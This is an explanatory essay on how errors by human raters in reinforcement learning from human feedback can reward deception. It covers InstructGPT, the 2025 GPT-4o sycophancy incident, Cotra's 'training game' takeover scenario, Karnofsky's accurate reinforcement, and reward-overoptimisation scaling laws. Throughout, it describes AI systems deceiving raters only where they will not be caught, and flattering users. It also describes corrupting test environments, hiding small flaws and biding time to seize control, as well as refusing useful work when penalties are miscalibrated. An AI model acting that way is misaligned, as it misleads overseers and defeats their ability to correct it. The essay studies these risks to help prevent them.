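# Reducing Rater Error So That Training on Human Feedback Does Not Reward Deception

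## How human feedback can reward deception

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mostly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it because recognising a helpful or truthful answer is usually easier than writing down what makes it so. A well-known weakness of the method is that it rewards bad outputs when the people scoring them are mistaken or misled. In 2022 several researchers argued that a capable enough model would learn from this to mislead people whenever doing so earned more reward. One proposed remedy is to make the scoring so accurate that misleading people no longer earns more reward.

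### From scores to behaviour

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The resulting model then wrote four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The contractors served as raters, the term for people or systems that score a model's output during training.

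The team next trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number $r$, and the training adjusts those numbers until they fit the raters' choices under the formula

$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the two numbers are equal, raters split evenly. When A's number is higher by 1, about 73% prefer A, and when it is higher by 2, about 88% do.

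In the last stage, the model in training, called the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model, rather than a person, scored each answer, and an algorithm reinforced high-scoring answers by adjusting the policy to make them more likely. The team could then collect new rankings of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So human feedback does not always make models less truthful. When raters can see that a claim is invented, they mark it down, and the policy makes fewer such claims.

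The policy learns what raters prefer, which can be far from the truth. During InstructGPT's training, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, and they put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group about 70% of the time. These figures don't measure how often raters were wrong, because some disagreement is a matter of taste and raters who share a false belief will agree with one another.

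Developers have since added other sources of score, and today people, reward models, automated tests and model judges score a single system's training together.

### How a false answer wins

Suppose the prompt asks whether an astronaut standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. One answer is that the wall is a few metres wide, far too narrow to see from that distance. The other is that yes, it is the only human structure visible from the Moon. The policy was trained on plenty of text that debunks this story, but seven in ten raters grew up believing it and pick the second answer.

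The reward model fits those choices by scoring the false answer about 0.85 higher than the correct one, because $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The policy then gets more reward for repeating the myth than for correcting it. The three raters who knew the answer was false only made this difference smaller.

If instead every rater knows the truth but one in five clicks the wrong button, the honest answer still scores higher, by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$. It would score slightly higher even if 45% of the clicks were slips. These slips are random error, meaning scoring mistakes that the policy cannot predict. Systematic error recurs in recognisable situations, so a policy can learn to exploit it. Random error slows training but averages out with more data, whereas more data from the same raters reinforces a systematic error.

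A systematic error can lead training to reward deception even if most raters don't make it. If only three in ten people believe that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon, honest answers will score higher on average. But if the person who asks the question also scores the answer, almost everyone who asks *why* astronauts can see the wall will hold the false belief. The reward model also reads the prompt, so it can learn that agreement scores well after this wording and correction scores well after a neutral one, and the policy can learn to answer each kind of question accordingly. Here, a systematic error is exploitable if a misleading output scores higher than an honest one and the policy can predict that it will. Average accuracy across all prompts can be high even when a small share of them produce exploitable errors.

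A policy can learn to mislead raters without understanding people. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping the ball. It learned this by trial and error. Some early attempts happened to look right from the camera's angle, raters scored them well, and the policy made more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

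Different scoring methods make different kinds of error. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes combining three automatic methods. Fixed rules are precise but only cover what a rule can express. Reward models give consistent scores, but a policy can more easily game them through superficial patterns. Language models acting as judges are harder to game in this way, but their scores vary more. Using judges instead of reward models therefore replaces some systematic error with random error, which is usually a good trade for preventing deception.

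### Deception, manipulation and sycophancy

Deception, manipulation and sycophancy are different ways of getting an undeserved score. An output is deceptive when it leads the rater to believe something that the policy has the information to recognise as false. Manipulation exploits the rater's feelings or biases, and may do so without any false statements. For example, an answer can score better because it seems hardworking, kind or sympathetic to the rater's politics. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, and it can be deceptive, manipulative or merely irritating.

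Deception is the hardest of these to establish because it depends on what the policy "knows". Ouyang and colleagues wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing the model's output with its beliefs. Since they could not read those beliefs, they measured whether its statements were true instead. Most evidence in this area has the same limit. It can show that a false output scored higher than a true one and that the policy then produced more such outputs, which is enough to say that training rewarded misleading the rater.

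On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a model behind the widely used ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

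That account is OpenAI's first diagnosis of several changes made at once, and it doesn't isolate the thumbs signal as the cause. Little of the review caught the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, roughly as one would expect if the problem was that the model gave people what they like. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

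### Cotra's scenario

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument that connects chatbot flattery to catastrophe in a July 2022 post, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do a scientist's computer-based work. Magma uses what she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, which is reinforcement learning across a very wide range of hard tasks, with rewards from human judgement and, where convenient, from automatic measures such as whether code compiles. She keeps "human feedback" in the name because she expects human judgement to stay central, and because many researchers who already distrusted fully automatic rewards thought human feedback was safe.

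Cotra makes three assumptions. Under "racing forward", Magma trains the most powerful model it can and does not stop even when such models could defeat humanity if they tried. Under "HFDT scales far" (HFDT stands for human feedback on diverse tasks), scaling this training to larger models and harder tasks is enough to produce a system that can advance science by itself. Under the "naive safety effort", Magma works seriously on everyday safety problems, such as prejudiced speech or a model deleting a codebase, but takes only obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra thought the scaling assumption plausible. She adopted the other two to see what happens without special countermeasures, and says she is not asserting them.

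Cotra argues that the training makes Alex a competent planner with a broad understanding of the world, including that it is a model in training and what its raters know, like and overlook. She calls this situational awareness, and compares Alex to an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks.

The raters who train Alex, Cotra's hypothetical AI, make systematic errors. Had the Catholic Church trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for lying about heliocentrism than for reporting it, and Cotra thinks it would be very surprising if modern developers had no comparable blind spots. People also underrate rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many victims, so an efficient-looking plan that carries such a risk will tend to score well.

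Because honesty sometimes scores lower, training favours a strategy that Cotra calls playing the training game. A model using this strategy acts as raters like to see, including on every safety test, but knowingly ignores their intent when that scores higher. Most of the time, this looks the same as good behaviour. Ngo and colleagues describe nearly the same pattern as deceptive reward hacking, in which a policy usually behaves as intended and exploits a flaw only where it predicts that its supervisors won't notice.

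Cotra is mainly concerned with what this strategy leads to once Magma deploys huge numbers of copies of Alex to do research. She does not claim that it does great harm inside the laboratory, and employees and politicians use it constantly. The deployed copies speed up technology, including the technology that produces more copies, and people lose track of the details and fall back on rewarding crude signs of success such as rising profits. At some point the surest way to get high reward is to seize control of whatever issues it. She argues that control would also help Alex if it wanted something other than reward. If Magma catches and punishes a failed attempt, Alex would probably learn to wait for a better moment.

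She presents this as a likely default, with hedges that summaries often drop. She thinks a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold, but she calls this claim narrow and isn't confident even of that. She also describes the single giant training run as a simplification that doesn't match what she mainly expects. The main objection she considers is that training might favour honesty anyway, perhaps because telling the truth is simpler to learn, or because a model punished early for crude tricks acquires a lasting aversion to them. She replies that this might decide the outcome if honesty and the training game earned similar rewards, but she expects the training game to earn significantly more. She also thinks it would be odd for a training method to be good enough to produce a scientist and yet miss a strategy that consistently earns more reward.

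Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. When raters share a false belief, a lie that matches it earns more reward than the truth, which follows almost directly from basing reward on their ratings. Researchers have tested whether policies find and exploit rare opportunities of this kind. The step from gaming raters to seizing power was conjecture when Cotra wrote it, and she doubted she could learn much about it from experiments on the models of 2022, because they lacked the planning ability and situational awareness that the scenario requires.

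### Removing the errors

If training teaches models to deceive because raters' errors reward deception, one solution is to remove those errors. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager at the time, later argued for this approach, which he called accurate reinforcement. Its advantage is that if an honest answer never scored worse than a misleading one in training, nobody has to work out what the model is thinking or outwit it afterward.

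According to Cotra's post, honesty earns as much reward as playing the training game only if training includes no situation in which Alex could realise that being dishonest or manipulative would raise its reward. The post also gives a reason to doubt that anyone can fully meet this condition. Even if it were met, the two strategies would score equally, and something other than the scores would determine which one the model learns. Cotra suspected it would still learn to play the training game, but did not argue for this.

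Cotra also considers finding better raters. Alex could answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round score the answers for honesty. Or third-graders could ask the questions while sixth-graders score the answers, then sixth-graders could ask while ninth-graders score, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns to always expect a better-informed judge. Cotra expected this to stop some kinds of deception. But she objects that even the best available raters can be wrong, as the Church's finest scholars would have been when they marked down heliocentrism, and Alex could work out who those raters are and aim its answers at them.

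How much this matters depends on the task. She thought that requiring proof would likely work well where a model can back its claim with a proof that anyone can check, as in mathematics, or with an easy and decisive demonstration, as in much of physics. She named policy, economics, sociology and parts of biology as fields where no such proof is available and raters have to judge between arguments that a clever writer can slant.

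## Deciding how accurate the feedback must be

How accurate the feedback must be depends on the kind of dishonesty it must discourage. If raters are right slightly more often than not, a policy that always lies will score lower than an honest one. A policy that lies only when it expects to get away with it is much harder to outscore.

### Three policies

Suppose a training run consists of many separate episodes. In each one the policy answers a question, either honestly or misleadingly, and a rater gives 1 to an answer that looks right and 0 to one that looks wrong. In 99% of episodes the rater spots misleading answers. In the other 1% the rater holds a false belief that the policy can detect, perhaps from the wording of the question, so the misleading answer scores 1 and the honest one scores 0.

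| Policy | Score where the rater is right (99%) | Score where the rater is wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Always deceptive | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Honest except where deception pays | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Suppose the developer hires better raters and halves the error rate to 0.5%. The honest policy's average rises to 0.995 and the always deceptive policy's falls to 0.005, but the selective deceiver still averages 1.00. Its lead over the honest policy shrinks from 0.01 to 0.005.

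Selective deception outscores honesty at any error rate above zero. If the rater is wrong in a share $e$ of episodes, honesty averages $1-e$ and selective deception averages 1, so selective deception leads by $e$. Better raters shrink this lead but eliminate it only when $e$ is zero. The always deceptive policy loses to honesty as soon as $e$ drops below one half. Raters who are 99% accurate therefore make the always deceptive policy score worse than honesty, but selective deception still leads by 0.01.

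### When the policy cannot predict the errors

The result changes if the errors are random. Suppose the rater is again wrong in 1% of episodes, but only because of slips that are equally likely in any episode. The honest policy still averages 0.99 and the always deceptive one 0.01, but the selective deceiver can no longer predict which episodes the rater will get wrong. If it deceives in one episode out of a hundred, it averages about 0.980, which is worse than honesty, because the rater catches the lie 99 times out of 100. Its best option is never to deceive, which earns the same reward as the honest policy.

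As in the Great Wall example, this holds even when slips are very common. Raters who are 60% accurate can therefore be safer to train on than raters who are 99% accurate, if the first group's mistakes are unpredictable and the second group's aren't.

Most real errors fall somewhere between these two cases, and where they fall depends on the policy as well as the rater. Suppose the rater still errs on 1% of episodes, but only on medical questions, which make up 5% of episodes. The rater is then wrong about one medical question in five. A policy that can recognise a medical question, but knows nothing more about the rater, would get more reward on these questions by being honest (0.8 on average) than by misleading the rater (0.2).

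Now suppose the policy has also learned that all of these errors concern home remedies, which make up a fifth of the medical questions. The rater is wrong every time on that subject, so a misleading answer always wins. The rater makes the same mistakes as before, and only the policy's knowledge has changed.

Honest answers must therefore score higher on average than misleading ones within every group of situations that the policy can tell apart. An overall accuracy figure cannot establish this, and scores that met the requirement for last year's model may fail it for this year's.

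### When the policy is unsure

A policy will often suspect that a rater is mistaken without being certain. Let $q$ be the probability that it is right when it thinks it sees an opportunity. If it is right, the misleading answer earns $G$ more than the honest one would have. If it is wrong, the rater spots the deception and the answer earns $L$ less. The average result of trying is

$$qG-(1-q)L$$

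This is above zero, and deception pays, when

$$q>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the examples so far, the gain and the penalty were both 1, so deception increased expected reward whenever the policy assigned it more than a 50% chance of success. If the penalty is nine times the gain, that probability has to be above 90%, and if it is 99 times the gain, above 99%.

A developer can therefore discourage deception by raising $L$ or lowering $q$. One way to lower $q$ is to stage false opportunities, in which cheating appears to be rewarded but raters are watching for it. Another is to vary who scores the answers, for example by having a Republican score the answer to a Democrat's question. Cotra considered both and expected them to make a model somewhat less manipulative, because it would be less able to predict its audience.

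Cotra objects that the model would respond by learning to estimate how likely it is to be in a staged situation, and would sometimes correctly conclude that this is unlikely. For example, if a model finds a security flaw by using knowledge of computer hardware that nobody at the company has, it can be fairly confident that the flaw is not a trap, because no developer could have staged it. In such a case $q$ is close to 1. When $q$ equals 1, the policy recognises the error with certainty and never makes the mistake that would incur the penalty, so the penalty drops out of the formula, however large it is.

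### Does a very small lead matter?

The table shows why Cotra's condition for a tie between honesty and the training game is so strict. She argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that if the model can see that dishonesty gets more reward in even a few situations, it has reason to keep looking for them. She thought that removing all such situations would take especially clever training schemes, extraordinary caution, or both, because the model would probably know things about its raters' biases that the raters didn't.

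Cotra's arithmetic correctly identifies which policy would score highest, but training does not necessarily find that policy. A lead of 0.01, or of 0.0001, might be too small to have any effect.

Reinforcement adjusts one policy a little at a time, according to how well particular answers scored, rather than comparing the average scores of finished policies. When the policy happens to give a misleading answer in an exploitable episode, that answer scores a full point higher than the honest one, and training reinforces it at full strength. The lead in average score is only 0.01 because such episodes are rare.

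In a simplified model, where a single adjustable number sets how often the policy deceives in these episodes, the average push towards deception is

$$e\times p(1-p)\times G$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the policy currently gives the misleading answer when it has the chance. When $p$ is close to zero the push is weak, because training can only reinforce answers the policy actually gives. With $e=0.01$, $G=1$ and $p=0.01$, the push is about 0.0001, and it is 25 times stronger when $p$ reaches one half. Halving the error rate halves the push at every value of $p$, so the same change in $p$ takes about twice as many episodes. In this model, more accurate raters delay the deception, and a developer avoids it only if training ends before the policy learns it.

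Whether the policy discovers an exploitable error depends on the length of the run. The last stage of InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts. If 1% of them had been exploitable, and the policy had tried a misleading answer in one exploitable episode out of a hundred, there would have been about 310 opportunities and a 96% chance of at least one successful deception. If only 0.01% had been exploitable, there would have been about three opportunities and a 3% chance. A lead of 0.0001 would then probably have had no effect, because the policy would never have discovered it. In a run of ten million episodes, however, the same error rate gives a thousand opportunities, and at least one success is almost certain.

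This standard is looser than Cotra's, which requires exploitable errors to be too rare for the policy to find and for training to reinforce. The looser standard makes sense for a policy that discovers tricks by accident, like the simulated claw that learned to block the camera. It offers much less protection against the kind of model Cotra had in mind, which can work out what its raters believe. Such a model doesn't need to stumble on the misleading answer, so $p$ might be high the first time an opportunity appears. Experiments have to settle the separate question of whether honesty is easier to learn, and so is learned despite a slightly lower score.

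People also disagreed about whether exploitable situations are rare. In the discussion of Cotra's post, one reader argued that once a model has reliable ways of doing what people want, there is little pressure on it to care about the score itself. The reader thought that doing what people want would fail to earn the highest score only because of operator errors and other very rare events. Cotra disagreed because she thought that in basically every complex episode, a model could do a little better by thinking about its reward and being slightly less than forthright, for example by covering up small flaws in its work.

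If she is right, the worked example assumes the wrong distribution of gains. A gain of 0.01 in every episode produces the same average lead as a gain of 1 in one episode out of a hundred, but the developer has to handle it differently. The policy doesn't need luck to find the small gain, because it is available in every episode. Random errors can hide any single gain, but over a long run they average out and the gain doesn't. The developer would need scoring precise enough to rate an answer that hides a small flaw below one that admits it, and finding the few raters who hold a badly mistaken belief would hardly help.

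Another comment asked for a thorough list of the ways in which human feedback conflicts with what people want, so that researchers could estimate how many they had not yet found. I think this was the right request, because the 2022 argument depended on how often such conflicts occur, which neither side had measured.

### Accurate reinforcement

Karnofsky's August 2022 proposal used Cotra's imaginary company, Magma. He supposed that Magma was within a year of being able to build a system that could transform the world, and that it had six months to two years to reduce the danger before anyone else was likely to deploy one. He recommended several measures, including accurate reinforcement, which means training a model on difficult and valuable tasks while making sure that the scores are correct and that the model has not manipulated them.

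His example is a model that writes computer programs. Raters describe what a program should do, run tests on the result, read the code, and ask the model what will happen when they run it. The model might write code that quietly corrupts the testing environment, so that the program seems to perform better than it does. If raters miss this, training reinforces the search for tricks they won't notice. Accurate reinforcement requires some way to catch the corruption and mark the model down for it.

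Karnofsky thought several tools might help:

- Raters could split a task into parts small enough to judge.
- Researchers might learn to read a model's internal state, and so judge more than its outputs.
- Other AI systems could examine the work. An AI examiner would not have to be cleverer than people in general, since it would only need whatever unusual ability allowed the first model to see an opportunity that people had missed.
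- Magma could increase its models' abilities in small steps, and so avoid having to supervise a model far more capable than its most trusted systems.

His stated goal was that models should rarely or never be able to deceive their supervisors. This is looser than Cotra's standard because it allows rare exceptions, and he suggested two ways to compensate for the remaining errors. One was skewed reinforcement, which gives especially large penalties for the kinds of misbehaviour that are hardest to detect. The other was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and then penalise it.

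He did not think accurate reinforcement would be enough. He wrote that perfect accuracy could, in theory, stop training from actively rewarding undetected manipulation, one of the main sources of danger. But it would leave open how a model behaves after deployment, when it may have opportunities it never had in training. He also expected none of his measures to work if models became vastly more capable than the people and systems supervising them. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%.

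### Penalties that outweigh the gains

Karnofsky thought that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could greatly reduce the returns to it, so Magma's checks would not have to be perfect. Two researchers who replied to his proposal agreed that a large penalty can make up for a small chance of detection, but argued that this works only if the supervisors know how small the chance is.

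Suppose a certain kind of deception earns the model a reward of 1 when undetected, and supervisors would set the penalty at 1 if they always caught it. They believe they catch it half the time, so they double the penalty to 2 and expect each attempt to lose 0.5 on average. But they catch it only 5% of the time, and the model knows this. Each attempt therefore gains 0.85 on average, and the penalty would have to exceed 19 to make deception unprofitable.

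A larger penalty lets raters miss more deceptions, but it also requires them to make fewer false accusations. The reply's second point is that supervisors also accuse honest models by mistake. Suppose an honest, useful answer normally earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. With a penalty of 19, the answer will earn less on average than the refusal if raters wrongly condemn more than 5% of such answers. With a penalty of 99, the limit is 1%. Above that limit, the model does best by refusing to do anything useful. If raters condemn honest answers as often as deceptive ones, no penalty, whatever its size, favours honesty.

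Third, a penalty can deter deception in advance only if the model expects the penalty and cares about it. Otherwise, the penalty only makes the model less likely to repeat deceptions that raters have caught. If raters catch a kind of deception 5% of the time, training would then reinforce it in the other 95% of attempts.

Penalties can still be useful despite these objections. When raters can be certain that an output was deceptive, as when they can confirm from a test log that a model tampered with its tests, false accusations are rare and a heavy penalty has few downsides. Penalties work least well where raters disagree about what is misleading, which includes many of the fields in which Cotra expected raters to make systematic errors.

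### Oversight as a matter of degree

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge work they could not judge reliably unaided. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that the main concern should be models that take far too many actions for people to judge, even though people could judge any particular action given enough time. He considered this case more important than the one researchers often describe, in which a model's actions are too subtle for anyone ever to understand. When the difficulty is the number of actions, the purpose of better methods is to get more accurate judgements for the same cost.

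When a model fixes a bug in a large program, a reviewer has to understand part of the program, the model's tests and what the fix was supposed to do, and check that the model hasn't added a security hole. The reviewer needs to know how good this fix is, not what the best possible fix would be. An expert could probably judge that in a week, but might not be able to in ten minutes.

On this view, a developer has to decide how much to spend on each judgement, which determines how subtle a deception has to be to succeed. Suppose a developer can pay for 5,000 hours of rating. It could spend ten minutes on each of 30,000 answers or an hour on each of 5,000. If the quick ratings were exploitable 1% of the time and the slow ones 0.1% of the time, the policy would have about 300 opportunities to exploit a rating under the first plan and about five under the second. Shlegeris noted that if larger models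 learn more from each example, developers of powerful models may do best to collect far fewer and much more expensive scores than they do now. However, slower ratings can make training less effective because the scores arrive late.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also treats successful oversight as a matter of probability. It models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability, each with an Elo score like a chess player's. Under the standard chess formula, evenly matched players each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance. In the paper's framework, a player's oversight score rises with its general intelligence only between two plateaus, a lower one where the player is incompetent at the task and an upper one where it has already mastered it.

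Numbers like these can help a developer decide where to spend money, but a probability of successful oversight is still an average. In the three-policy comparison, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts the selective deceiver's lead to a tenth, but it still leads. Treating accuracy as a matter of degree makes more sense when people review a model's actions before those actions take effect. Stopping nine dangerous actions out of ten prevents those nine, but penalising nine deceptions out of ten during training may teach the policy to specialise in the kind that goes unpenalised.

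Shlegeris's view also depends on how capable the model is. He expected much of the risk to come from early models that aren't much smarter than people, and he found it implausible that such a model could do something dangerous that a project couldn't uncover by spending its whole budget. If a model's dangerous actions could go undetected even then, spending more on each judgement would no longer help.

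### A checklist of standards

A developer who says its feedback is accurate enough could mean any of six things. The figure it is most likely to have is a false positive rate, the share of wrong or bad outputs that raters accept as good. When calculated over all outputs, that rate supports only the weakest claim in this table.

| Claim | What the developer has to show | What could still go wrong |
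|---|---|---|
| Raters are right on average | Honest answers outscore misleading ones over the whole run | The policy deceives only where raters are wrong |
| Oversight is as good as the budget allows | How subtle a deception has to be to survive the time spent on each judgement | Subtler deceptions still pay |
| Exploitable errors are too rare to matter | The expected number of opportunities in the run, and how readily the policy tries them | A longer run or a more capable policy finds them |
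| Penalties outweigh gains | The true detection rate, and a rate of false accusations low enough for the size of the penalty | The policy recognises some errors with near certainty |
| The policy cannot predict the errors | Honest answers score higher in every group of situations that the policy can tell apart | A more knowledgeable policy distinguishes finer groups |
| No exploitable situation exists | No episode in which the model could realise that dishonesty would earn more | Honesty only ties, so the scores do not determine which policy the model learns |

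## How training magnifies small errors

A rater's error rate depends on which outputs the rater sees, and training changes those outputs. The three-policy comparison left this out because it fixed the share of episodes in which the rater was wrong. A score can be right on average for a policy's answers at the start of training and badly wrong for its answers at the end, because training moves the policy towards whatever the score overrates.

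### Five answers to one question

Imagine a question to which a policy gives one of five answers, each with a true value out of ten.

| Answer | Chance at the start | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 40% | 6 | 6 |
| Correct but thin | 30% | 4 | 4 |
| Partly wrong | 19% | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, thorough and open about a gap | 10% | 8 | 7 |
| False but confident and polished | 1% | 0 | 10 |

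Raters take a point off the best answer because they dislike the admission, and they give the worst answer full marks because they don't notice that it is false. These errors cancel in the average, so the average true value and the average score of the policy's answers are both 4.78.

The simplest way to raise the score is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

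| $n$ | Average score | Average true value | Share of kept answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 1% |
| 4 | 6.37 | 6.31 | 4% |
| 16 | 7.29 | 6.50 | 15% |
| 64 | 8.42 | 4.20 | 47% |
| 256 | 9.77 | 0.61 | 92% |

A little selection helps, and at $n=4$ the score is still close to the true value. By $n=64$ the answers are worse than with no selection, although the average score has kept rising. The raters haven't changed, but they now overrate nearly half of the answers they see instead of one in a hundred. With correct scores, the average true value at $n=256$ would have been almost exactly 8.

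A reward model can also turn random error into systematic error. If a few raters' slips happen to favour an unusual phrase, the reward model may learn to overrate that phrase whenever it appears. The policy can then learn to use the phrase, though it couldn't have predicted the original slips.

### True reward against drift

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise a policy against a reward model before true reward falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without error. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models.

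They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or drift for short:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting policy's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the optimised policy's. Drift is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every answer, and it grows as the optimised policy gives more probability to answers that were rare under the starting policy. With natural logarithms, drift is measured in nats. Keeping the best of 16 answers produces a drift of about 1.8 nats, and keeping the best of 1,000 produces about 5.9.

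If $d$ is the square root of the drift, the gain in true reward followed these two curves, for best-of-$n$ sampling and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Under best-of-$n$, true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Past the point where the gain is lost, the policy is worse than before training. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

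Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-$n$ curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In the only comparison of policy sizes, a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

This early result comes from GPT-3-era models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train a policy directly on preferences, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those methods.

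Gao and his co-authors found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater, trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and recorded the highest true reward that each one allowed. Their theory assumes that the true values of answers follow a bell curve. It predicts that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

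$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the drift that the developer allows. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained about 99% of the variation in the peaks, though a curve in $\log M$ did almost as well.

If this law is right, allowed drift should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more drift. Doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The trend held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, which supports the earlier point that random error mostly slows training. Aouad et al. did not test human raters, and they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a policy.

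*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which almost any objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough. Under those conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

The experiments on reward models studied misplaced optimisation rather than deception. The rater's preferences were correct by definition, so the rater could not be fooled, and every error came from learning those preferences imperfectly. Gao and colleagues say that their curves do not account for raters who choose what only appears to match their intent, and warn that the curves may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the score.

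### Low average error does not prevent large losses

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from its training, but a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the five-answer example, the average size of the score's errors is only 0.2 points out of ten. If the false answer were a hundred times rarer before training, the average would fall to about 0.1. But the false answer would still have the highest score, so a policy trained hard enough would give it every time and lose 8 points compared with the best available answer, a shortfall called regret. No matter how low its average error, a reward model can still overrate a rare answer enough to cause the same regret.

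A guarantee is possible if the test data cover the outputs that training will lead to. Suppose the developer considers only policies that give no answer more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the test data, and picks the one with the highest score. If the average size of the errors on the test data is $\varepsilon$, then it is at most $C\varepsilon$ on the outputs of any policy in this group. The chosen policy may be overrated by that much, and the truly best one underrated by that much, so

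$$\text{regret}\leq 2C\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $C=2$, the policy loses at most 0.8 points compared with the best policy in the group. In the example at $n=256$, the false answer rose from 1% of answers to 92%, so $C$ is at least 92. The formula's limit on the loss is then at least 37 points, which guarantees nothing because the scale has only ten points.

Another approach is to use a pessimistic reward model, which gives lower scores to answers for which there is little data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on an ordinary reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided that the data meet a coverage condition.

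Neither approach helps if the raters who label the test data share a false belief, as in the Great Wall example, because the test then measures only how well the reward model predicts the raters' labels.

### When limiting drift fails

Most developers limit drift with a penalty. The standard objective is the average score minus $\tau$ times the drift, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The penalty keeps the policy near outputs on which the reward model is more likely to be right. Gao and his co-authors found in 2022 that it gave no higher true reward for the same drift than stopping early, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

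Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a drift limit can fail completely when scores have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. If the scores of the starting policy's answers have a heavy tail, then for any target score and any drift limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

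For example, suppose the chance that an answer scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy could, in 0.5% of cases, give answers that score above 1,000, and otherwise behave as before. This would raise its average score by at least 5, but its drift would be only about 0.07 nats, less than half the drift from keeping the better of two answers. If it instead gave answers that score above 100,000 in 0.005% of cases, it would gain at least as much with a drift of about 0.001 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, true value hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. With a light tail, where the chance falls as $e^{-t}$, the first policy's drift would be about 5 nats.

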